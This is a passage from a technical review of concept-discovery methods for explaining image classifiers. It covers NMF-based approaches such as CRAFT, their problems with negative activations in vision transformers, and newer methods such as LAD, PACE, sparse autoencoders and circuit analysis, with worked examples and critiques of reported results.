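Here $a$ is the activation at one location. This is a non-negative least squares problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and it is quick to solve. Solving it at all 49 locations gives a small map for each concept.

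Finding $U$ and $W$ together is much harder. Solvers alternate between them, fixing one while they improve the other, and end in a local minimum that can depend on the starting values. Even an exact solution may not be unique. The activations (2, 3) and (3, 2) can be built from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the two activations could also be the concepts themselves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, NMF has a unique solution if the data contain sufficiently pure examples. In the example above, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were also among the activations, no other pair of non-negative concepts could produce them both.

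### CRAFT: crops, a ranking and a second pass

The best-known method of this family is *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023). It starts with all the images the model assigns to a class, even wrongly, because the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.

CRAFT cuts random crops from these images and enlarges each one to the model's input size. Most modern networks had crops in their training data. The earlier method ACE cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a fixed value, which introduces edges and blank areas that were absent from training. The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages the activations over all locations to get one row of $A$ per crop. NMF then gives $U$ and $W$ as before.

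To interpret a concept, one looks at the crops with the highest strengths in its column of $U$. For "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found six concepts that they interpret as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Four of these are not parts of a saw, so the network had apparently learned what tends to surround one. A heatmap that covered the person and the tree would not have separated these concepts. In another example, the network labels an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts look like dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

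Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where both patches of grass are just rows. ICE could separate them if the network represents them differently, for instance near the image border.

#### Ranking the concepts

A concept that helps to reconstruct the activations may have no effect on the class score. TCAV would measure the effect with a gradient, but Fel and colleagues consider gradients too noisy, especially at layers far from the output. They vary the strengths instead. For each concept $i$ they draw a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, multiply the concept's strengths by it, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. After many draws they compute the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

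$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator measures how much $Y$ varies when only concept $i$ changes, averaged over the possible settings of the others.

If the output were $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1, since variance grows with the square of the coefficient. If it were $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, both indices would be 4/7, or about 0.57. They add up to more than one because both include the interaction. The index has no sign, so unlike TCAV, it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

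In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. Researchers disagree about how far deletion tests can be trusted in general.

#### Maps and sub-concepts

Because CRAFT averages over locations, its concept strengths don't show where a concept is in the image. Fel and colleagues recover the location by differentiating through the least squares problem that produces the strengths. The solution has no simple formula to differentiate, but it satisfies known optimality conditions, and the implicit function theorem uses these to give the derivative of each strength with respect to the activations. The chain rule then extends this derivative to the pixels. Any gradient-based heatmap method can therefore be applied to the strength of "blade" instead of the score of "chain saw",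 which gives each concept its own map.

CRAFT's last step breaks down concepts that people can't interpret. Late layers of a classifier give all images of a class similar activations, which can merge distinct properties. CRAFT therefore takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the unclear concept is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, producing a set of sub-concepts. When Fel and colleagues had people use CRAFT's explanations to predict a model's output, the explanations helped in two of three scenarios.

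### Negative activations

CRAFT assumes that no activation is below zero. Many convolutional networks ensure this with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but activations in a ViT can be negative.

If the concepts are again (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation is (−1, 2), the closest match with non-negative strengths is (0, 2). The −1 is lost, and adding more non-negative concepts doesn't recover it.

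The lost part can affect the prediction. If the classification head's vector for some class is (−2, 1), the original activation (−1, 2) gives a score of (−1)(−2) + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction gives a score of 2, because it loses the negative entry that contributed the other half.

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) attributes the negative values to GELU, the smooth function that transformers use instead of ReLU. This is only part of the explanation, since GELU never goes below about −0.17. Each attention step and each MLP adds its output to the patch token, and both end in a linear map that can return any number, so a ViT built with ReLU would have negative tokens too.

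One could make the activations non-negative before the factorization, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may distort the structure of the activation space. For example, the cosine similarity of (−1, 2) and (2, 3) is 0.50. Adding 1 to every number gives (0, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.80, so two rather different activations now look closely related. The shift also turns an activation of (0, 0) into (1, 1), which the factorization then has to represent with concepts. Clipping the negative values keeps zeros at zero but discards the evidence in those values before the factorization starts.

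### Factorizations that accept negative numbers

The usual remedy is Semi-NMF, which allows negative values in the concepts but not in the strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that research on network activations has mostly moved to it. Convex-NMF keeps the concepts closer to the data. The survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) defines it as requiring every concept to be a combination of actual activations with non-negative weights. The work on video transformers uses this version and also requires the weights to add up to one, so each concept is a weighted average of activations.

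| Method | Activations | Concepts | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | non-negative |
| Convex-NMF | any sign | combinations of activations | non-negative |
| k-means | any sign | averages of clusters | a single 1 per row, otherwise 0 |

The table includes k-means, the standard clustering method, because the survey treats Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF as relaxed forms of it. These forms let an activation belong to several clusters to different degrees, rather than to only one.

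Semi-NMF fits the small example exactly. With the concepts (1, 0) and (−1, 2), the activation (−1, 2) has strengths 0 and 1, and (2, 3) has strengths 3.5 and 1.5. But in the fit of (2, 3), the concept (−1, 2) subtracts 1.5 from the first channel, and part of the concept (1, 0) only offsets that subtraction. Concepts can now cancel each other, which NMF ruled out, so a large strength no longer means that much of the concept remains in the sum.

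Semi-NMF also loses the guarantee of a unique solution. In NMF, pure examples of (1, 0) and (0, 1) determined the concepts only because all non-negative vectors lie in the quarter-plane between them. Semi-NMF allows concepts with negative entries, so it can also produce (0, 1) as ½ × (1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 2), and the pure examples no longer determine the concepts. Anyone interpreting the concepts of a ViT should therefore repeat the factorization from different starting values and check that the same concepts return.

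*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024), which deals with models that take images and text, adds a penalty on the total strength. For a new activation $z$ it solves

$$\min_{v \ge 0} \; \lVert z - Uv \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

where $U$ in this formula is the dictionary, $v$ holds the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Using 3.5 and 1.5 units of two concepts that partly cancel now costs more than using a little of one, so the penalty discourages cancellation and leaves fewer concepts active. Sparse autoencoders pursue the same aim with much larger dictionaries.

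*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares what different networks have learned. It takes 100 images per model and cuts each into 16 overlapping squares of 64 × 64 pixels, which it enlarges as CRAFT does. For ResNets it averages over locations and applies NMF. For ViTs it takes the CLS token of each crop and applies Semi-NMF. Because one vector describes the whole crop, the method doesn't have to interpret individual patch tokens, but it loses the fine location they might provide.

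So the non-negativity problem has workable solutions, though they reduce clarity somewhat. Results from a recent method suggest there are other obstacles.

### LAD: fixing the strengths with CLIP

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which reverses the factorization by starting with the strengths of named concepts and solving only for the concept vectors.

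GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A filter removes near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name. The next step uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a text. Akash and colleagues lay a grid over the photograph, draw a small red circle at one grid position, and compute CLIP's similarity between the marked photograph and "a photo of pointy ears". They do this for every position and phrase. The similarities form a table $S$, which takes the place of $U$ and stays fixed:

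$$\min_{W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - SW^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The problem is convex because only one table is unknown. Solving it takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT, although preparing the phrases and the CLIP maps takes about 20 seconds.

For a new image, LAD no longer uses CLIP's scores and instead fits the strengths by non-negative least squares. The map for "pointy ears" therefore shows where the classifier's activations contain the vector that LAD learned for that phrase. These locations can differ from where CLIP detects pointy ears.

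Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three forms of NMF on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. One of them, FACE, adds a penalty that keeps the classifier's output close to the original. On their deletion scale a higher score is better, because it stands for a larger loss of performance when the top concepts go. (The scale in the ConEx comparison ran the other way.)

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
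|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

When they let the strengths vary freely, which turns LAD back into ordinary NMF, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language steers the factorization towards directions that matter to the classifier. That may well be true, but CRAFT reaches 0.808 without any language. The 0.507 is close to the score of ICE, which also factorizes single locations, so using locations instead of crops probably explains part of the gap.

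#### The same method on a ViT-B/16

In a supplementary study, Akash and colleagues applied LAD to a ViT-B/16. They replaced the 14 × 14 patch tokens just before the last layer with LAD's reconstruction, then ran the last layer and the classification head on the result. The predicted label matched the original in 98 per cent of cases, and the insertion score was also 0.98. The deletion score was 0.02, meaning that removing the top concepts made almost no difference to the prediction.

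Akash and colleagues attribute the low score to the CLS token. LAD changes only the patch tokens, so the CLS token enters the last layer unchanged. By then it has collected information from the original image through eleven layers, and the classification head uses only this token. Deleting "large ears" from the patch tokens at this point comes too late to change the prediction much. The researchers mark the score as not comparable with the results on convolutional networks, so the fall from 0.902 to 0.02 doesn't measure how much worse the concepts are.

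The intact CLS token also undermines the two high scores, although this is an inference that Akash and colleagues don't make. They take 0.98 as a sign that LAD reconstructs the ViT's representation well. But if the CLS token can preserve the prediction when concepts are missing, it can also preserve it when the reconstruction is bad. The insertion score has the same weakness, because the model may already make the same prediction before any concepts are restored.

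There is also reason to expect a bad reconstruction, because LAD keeps both $S$ and $W$ non-negative, so their product cannot contain negative numbers. Akash and colleagues write that they ran it on patch tokens without modification, which means that every negative entry in a token is reconstructed as zero or a positive number. A simple control would be to replace the patch tokens with those of an unrelated photograph. If the label still agreed in nearly 98 per cent of cases, the score would not be evidence about the concepts.

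#### The diffuse maps

The maps don't depend on the CLS token, and they are the more informative result. LAD's maps fall on the named part in convolutional networks, but on the ViT they spread out and often cover the background or the outline of the object. For example, the map for "large ears" covers the elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded", a concept for a crocodile, highlights the rock and water around the animal. A few colour or texture concepts, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, are still located correctly.

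Some of these examples are weak evidence against the ViT, because "cold blooded" and "hunting stance" have no clear location in a photograph. The map for "hunting stance" covers the entire frame in a picture of a bear. "Large ears" is a real failure. It fits Shi and colleagues' finding that information from the object spreads into background tokens, and Akash and colleagues also attribute the problem to attention mixing the tokens. But least squares with the wrong sign constraints could also smear a map. If the concepts can't reproduce a token's negative values, the fit uses whichever concepts best match the positive ones. Repeating the study with Semi-NMF's constraint, where $W$ may take any sign, would help to separate the two causes.

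Negative activations also occur outside transformers. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, uses GELU and has feature maps with both positive and negative values. When Akash and colleagues used LAD on a ConvNeXt that classifies skin lesions, the deletion score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 on a ReLU network for retinal photographs. They note that the maps fell on the borders of the lesions and missed the interior. The negative activations may have contributed, but the two tasks differ too much to tell.

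Akash and colleagues conclude that concept discovery on ViTs will not be meaningful until there are methods built around the CLS token and a deletion test that accounts for it. The case for a new deletion test is convincing, but the claim that new methods are needed generalises from one method at one layer. At an earlier layer, the CLS token has not yet collected most of its information, so editing the patch tokens there should have more effect. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when they masked well-chosen patches at the input.

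### PACE: patch tokens as draws from clouds

*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) introduces PACE (Probabilistic Concept Explainers), a method designed for transformers that does not use factorization. PACE represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution in the space of patch tokens, with a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes its width and shape. The Gaussian can be centred anywhere in this space, so negative values need no special treatment.

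PACE is a statistical model of how the tokens might have arisen. It resembles the topic models that researchers use on text, which treat a document as a mixture of topics and each word as a draw from one of them. For an image $m$, the imagined process runs as follows:

1. Draw the image's concept proportions $\theta_m$, for example 60 per cent petal and 40 per cent leaf, from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard distribution over sets of proportions.
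2. For each patch $j$, draw one concept according to these proportions.
3. Draw the patch token $e_{mj}$ from that concept's Gaussian.
4. Draw the ViT's predicted label, with probabilities that depend on the average of the concepts over all patches.
5. For a pair of images, draw a yes-or-no answer to whether one is an altered version of the other.

In the third step, Wang and colleagues weight each patch by the attention $a_{mj}$ it receives from the CLS token in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The patch's token is counted $J \cdot a_{mj}$ times, where $J$ is the number of tokens. With 197 tokens, one that receives 2 per cent of the attention counts almost four times, and one that receives 0.1 per cent counts about 0.2 times. The CLS token influences the explanation through these weights, so patches that receive little of its attention in the last layer have little effect on the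 concepts.

Fitting the model means running the story backwards. The tokens, attention weights and labels are known, and an approximate method called variational inference estimates the rest by repeated updates. The update for a concept's centre, for instance, is a weighted average of tokens:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j} \phi_{mjk}\, a_{mj}\, e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j} \phi_{mjk}\, a_{mj}}$$

where $\phi_{mjk}$ is the estimated probability that patch $j$ of image $m$ belongs to concept $k$.

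The result explains the ViT at three levels. The centres and covariances describe the concepts across the dataset, and the patches nearest each centre show what its concept looks like. The proportions $\theta_m$ describe a single image, and the probabilities $\phi_{mj}$ describe a single patch. For the black-footed albatross, a seabird, Wang and colleagues interpret the three main concepts as ocean background, brown feathers and long wings. In a photograph of a pincushion flower, the proportions indicate a concept of green stems and leaves and another of purple petals. Individual patches from the stem and the petal fall under the matching concept.

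NMF represents concepts as directions, so a red, round patch can contain some "red" and some "round". PACE represents concepts as clouds and assumes that each patch comes from only one of them, so its probabilities only express doubt about which one. It has to assign the patch to "red", to "round", or to a separate cloud for things that are both. Heatmaps merge the two properties into one number, and PACE doesn't fully separate them either.

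#### Linear faithfulness

To test PACE, Wang and colleagues trained a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label the ViT gave each image from that image's $\theta_m$. Linear faithfulness is the share of test images for which this prediction matches the ViT's label. They explained a ViT-Base on four datasets, using 100 concepts each for PACE and CRAFT. Color is an artificial dataset with two classes of coloured squares. The others contain 102 kinds of flowers, 196 car models and 200 bird species. Saliency in the table is a plain gradient method and the strongest competing method.

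| Method | Color | Flowers | Cars | Birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

PACE's explanations also changed far less when Wang and colleagues altered the images, with an average relative change of 0.11 compared with 1.85 for CRAFT. The fifth step of the process trains PACE for this kind of stability, so a good score is unsurprising.

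CRAFT's average of 0.15 comes almost entirely from Color, where guessing would give 0.5. On the other three datasets it performs at chance. This is strangely low, because a hundred numbers computed from a ViT's activations in almost any sensible way should reveal something about the label. The negative values could be responsible, as could CRAFT's usual practice of building a separate dictionary for each class. With separate dictionaries, strength number 7 would mean one thing for tulips and another for roses, so a single linear classifier couldn't use it. The 0.15 average shows that CRAFT didn't work in this set-up, but it is weak evidence about factorization on ViTs in general. Saliency, at 0.64, is the more informative comparison.

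#### Does the predicted label leak into the score?

The surrogate has to guess the ViT's label from $\theta_m$. But PACE uses that same label to compute $\theta_m$, and it does so for test images too. The update for $\phi_{mjk}$ multiplies several factors, and one of them is

$$\exp\left[\frac{1}{J}\left(\eta_{\hat y, k} - \sum_n p_n\, \eta_{n,k}\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the ViT predicted, $\eta_{n,k}$ is a learned weight that links concept $k$ to class $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability that PACE's current concepts give to class $n$. If the ViT predicts "albatross", the factor raises the probability of every concept that PACE associates with albatrosses, in all patches. The resulting $\theta_m$ therefore depends partly on the predicted label.

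The size of the trace depends on the weights, but dividing by $J$ usually keeps it small. If the weight for the predicted class exceeds the average by 10, the exponent is 10/197, or about 0.05, and the factor is 1.05. With a difference of 100, the factor would be 1.66. A shift of 5 per cent is minor for one patch, but it goes in the same direction in every patch, and a logistic regression can detect that kind of regularity.

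The effect seems limited, because a surrogate that could read off the label would be right nearly every time, and on the car models the surrogate was right only half the time. Some of the competing methods also have access to the label, since a gradient method normally starts from the score of the predicted class. CRAFT doesn't, because its least squares fit uses only the activations. The comparison between 0.72 and 0.15 therefore favours PACE by an unknown amount, and the comparison between 0.72 and 0.64 probably does so less.

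One could settle this by omitting the factor when explaining test images and retraining the surrogate. A stricter check would give PACE a wrong label for each test image. If the surrogate then predicted those wrong labels more often than chance, that would confirm the leak. Either check could show only that the concepts correlate with the ViT's decision, not that the ViT uses them to reach it.

### Earlier methods on both architectures

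Akash and colleagues motivate their ViT study by claiming that no existing post-hoc method for discovering concepts is designed for both convolutional networks and ViTs, and that methods designed for convolutional networks do not apply to patch tokens.

As it stands, the claim is wrong. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* had extracted concepts from both ResNets and ViTs a year earlier. Elisha and colleagues also ran ConEx on both, and tested ACE, ICE and MCD the same way on a ViT-Base. All three ran on the ViT-Base, though they did worse than on the ResNet-50. PACE doesn't count against the claim, because Wang and colleagues built it only for transformers.

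A narrower claim is better supported, that none of the similarity study, ConEx and LAD gets well-placed concepts from both a convolutional network's feature maps and a ViT's patch tokens using one unchanged factorization. The similarity study switches from NMF to Semi-NMF for a ViT and uses the CLS token of each crop, which avoids the need to identify what a patch token contains. ConEx takes its candidate concepts from a language model and offers no concept maps for ViTs. LAD's own maps indicate that it doesn't get well-placed concepts from both architectures either.

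## Sparse autoencoders: large concept dictionaries for transformer tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Unlike plain NMF, it can represent the negative numbers in a ViT's tokens. A single dictionary with thousands of concepts serves all classes, whereas CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class. SAEs became popular in research on language models, and several groups have since applied them to ViTs.

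### From a token to a few concepts

The top-k SAE is a widely used version. For a token $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

The first formula, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the token and multiplies the result by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which has one row per concept, to give each concept a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result $z$ holds the concept strengths, which are never negative. The second formula, the decoder, computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one per concept, weighted by their strengths, and then adding the offset. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over many tokens.

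Another version has no fixed $k$. It sets negative scores to zero and adds to the loss a penalty on the total strength, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose each token has two numbers and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four vectors, and the offset is zero. The token (−1, 2), whose negative entry NMF lost, gets the scores −1, 1, 2 and −2. With $k = 2$, the SAE keeps the two highest scores, 1 and 2, and reconstructs the token exactly. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the 2 and returns (0, 2). The missing (−1, 0) is the residual, the part of the activation that the concepts don't explain.

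### What changes compared with NMF

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats k-means, NMF and SAEs as ways to approximate a table of activations by multiplying concept strengths by a dictionary of concepts, each under different constraints. In an SAE, as in Semi-NMF, strengths must be non-negative but concepts can have positive or negative values, so it can handle a ViT's tokens, which also have both.

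Semi-NMF finds the strengths by solving a small optimization problem for every new activation, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. SAEs also train on small batches, so the full table of activations never has to fit in memory. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images produce about 250 million patch tokens at 196 per image, and Fel and colleagues went through them 50 times.

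The dictionary can have many more entries than a token's vector has dimensions. This is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are present in any one activation. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could use all of these directions to represent concepts with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

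### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training the same SAE twice on the same tokens, with only the random seed changed, can produce two rather different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues measure this by pairing each concept $d_i$ in one dictionary with a different concept $d'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other. They choose the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

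For top-k SAEs on DINOv2, the stability was only 0.54. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability around 0.5, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts return and half are new. But the average could also be about 0.5 if every concept returned in a distorted form. Either way, a researcher who reports a concept in a ViT might not find it again after retraining the SAE.

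Their remedy, the Archetypal SAE, requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If the activations were (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), then (1, 1) could be a concept but (−5, 1) could not. An unrestricted SAE can learn directions far from any real token, and changing the activations along such a direction may have no meaningful effect on the model.

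Averaging over 250 million tokens is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, also allows a small deviation:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Here $C$ holds the fixed cluster centres, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one concept, and $\Lambda$ is the bounded deviation. The encoder and the top-k step stay the same.

The following results are for DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 concepts. The stable rank indicates roughly how many independent directions a dictionary spreads over.

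| Method | Variance explained (%) | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 5.9 |

RA-SAE combines the accurate reconstruction of an SAE with the stability of the older methods. Semi-NMF is also stable in practice, although in theory its solution isn't unique.

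Part of RA-SAE's gain may come from its set-up. Its dictionary has a stable rank 24 times lower than the top-k SAE's, so its entries are more alike and therefore easier to match between two runs. Fel and colleagues count the low rank as an advantage because they see it as a sign of structure. Their published code also starts each run with the first cluster centres as the dictionary. If the runs they compared used the same centres, those runs started from the same dictionary.

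A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues added two tests of what the concepts represent. The first measures how closely the best-matching concept aligns with each class vector in the classification head. With 32,000 concepts on a supervised ViT, the average alignment was 0.29 for a top-k SAE and up to 0.50 for RA-SAE. The second uses collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds, and tests whether some concept is active exactly when a given object is present. On the ViT, RA-SAE reached 95.9 per cent accuracy and the top-k SAE 83.3. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time if every kind appeared equally often, so RA-SAE's result is clearly good but the top-k SAE's is less impressive than it looks.

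### 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an RA-SAE to build a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for the Base-size DINOv2 with registers. The RA-SAE uses about eight concepts per token and explains more than 88 per cent of the variance. People adapt DINOv2 to a task by adding a linear layer, or probe, so the researchers could study which concepts each task uses.

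The calculation follows from the probe being linear. Its output for class $c$ is the dot product of a token with a weight vector $w_c$. Replacing the token with its reconstruction splits the output into one term per concept, $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_c)$. Averaging over all tokens in the evaluation set gives the concept importance

$$\varphi_{i,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i \cdot w_c)$$

A concept with an average strength of 0.5 and a dot product of 4 has an importance of 2. One with an average strength of 3 and a dot product of −1 has an importance of −3, so it counts against the class. Unlike the Sobol index in CRAFT, this measure can be negative. It's exact for the reconstructed tokens, but it applies only where everything after the SAE is linear.

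ImageNet classification used a wide range of concepts, while segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface, used a narrow set. All of the top 50 concepts for segmentation were active along object borders. For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues altered the photographs to remove or isolate particular cues, for instance by blurring out shadows, and recorded which concepts changed. The concepts fell into three groups: perspective lines, shadows, and transitions between fine and coarse texture.

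In the classification results, Fel and colleagues found an odd kind of concept that they call "Elsewhere". For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active all around the animal but not on it. It disappeared when they removed the animal, so it was not a background detector. When they hid random parts of the photograph thousands of times, the concept's strength depended mostly on whether the animal was visible.

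Fel and colleagues suggest that the concept represents "the object exists, but not here", though they acknowledge that it could simply be evidence about the object spread across other tokens. Shi and colleagues found that object information spreads into background tokens, which makes the simpler interpretation plausible. Either way, an overlay of the concept's strength marks the grass when the evidence came from the rabbit. Hiding parts of the image gives a better map, but took 8,000 passes through the network for each explanation.

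### Connecting concepts between layers

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how the model arrived at its concepts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains a top-k SAE at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and connects the concepts into a graph. The researchers labelled 200 concepts per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Early concepts were mostly colours, lines and positions, and later ones were parts and objects. One concept in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but not when the patch grid cuts through them. People found the concepts in the middle layers hardest to interpret.

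The importance of a connection from an earlier concept $u$ to a later concept $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ across the dataset. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the score, the connection has an importance of 3. The method combines a concept's effects across all tokens, since a graph with a separate node for every concept in every patch would be far too large to read.

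To explain a prediction, the researchers choose the most important concepts in the last layer, then the concepts in the previous layer that affect them most, and so on back to the start. They call the result a circuit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains "green" in the early layers, "round" from layer 6, "round fruit" by layer 8, and a concept specific to Granny Smiths from layer 9.

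They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by setting every concept outside the circuit to its median. Faithfulness is the share of the score that survives:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The table averages this percentage over circuits of different sizes. "Corrected" means the researchers adjusted the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs, and chose nodes by their connections to the nodes already in the circuit.

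| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random SAE concepts | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| neurons, corrected | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| SAE concepts, uncorrected | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| SAE concepts, corrected | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

These are strong results, but a circuit could preserve the score without having the right connections. The researchers also removed concepts from the circuit at one layer and measured how much the circuit's later concepts weakened. In the supervised ViT, the average reduction was 54.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for random circuits. The connections are real on average, but the margin over random circuits is much smaller than it was for faithfulness.

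The most practical test used the circuits to find spurious features, which often accompany a class without being part of it. The circuit for a freight car, for example, contained a concept for graffiti. Removing one such concept for each of seven classes made the ViT better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. A method that searches the whole training set for each class reached 0.917. The circuits needed only one image per class, though a person still had to decide that graffiti was irrelevant.

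### Reading connections from the weights

Averaging a circuit over many images is an expensive way to learn how a model works in general. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a layer's MLP and predicts what the MLPs of that layer and later ones will add to the token:

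$$z^{l} = \phi\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input of the MLP in layer $l$, $\hat{y}^l$ is its predicted output, and $\phi$ keeps only a few strengths above zero. A concept found in layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to the output of layer 9.

Chen and colleagues first compute the connection between an earlier concept $s$ and a later concept $t$ from the weights alone. They add up everything $s$ writes into the layers between the two concepts and take the dot product of that sum with the encoder row for $t$. If this connection weight is large, activating $s$ raises the score of $t$. However, two concepts can have a large connection weight and almost never occur together, so they multiply each connection weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active.

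To test these global circuits, they set the ten most important earlier concepts for a class to their average strengths and measured classification accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. DINO in the table is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ranked by weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
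| ranked by joint activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ranked by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined ranking clearly finds concepts that matter. Chen and colleagues describe the global circuit as independent of the input, but this is true only of the raw weights, which are much worse at finding these concepts on their own. The combined ranking depends on the images used to count how often concepts are active together, so a different set of images could change it.

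The two quantities also support an automatic search for spurious correlations, which flags a concept if the model gives it a large weight but it is rarely active in photographs of the class. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the search flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had already identified as problems. A genuine but uncommon feature of a class would produce the same pattern, so a person would still need to check the list.

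Chen and colleagues use gradients to calculate circuits for individual images, much as the residual replacement model does. On CLIP, their circuits were 24.4 per cent more faithful on average than SAE circuits with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The size of this advantage depends on how good the SAE circuits were. In the residual replacement study, correcting the gradients raised the faithfulness of SAE circuits on CLIP from 52.2 to 82.3, a larger change than the advantage Chen and colleagues found.

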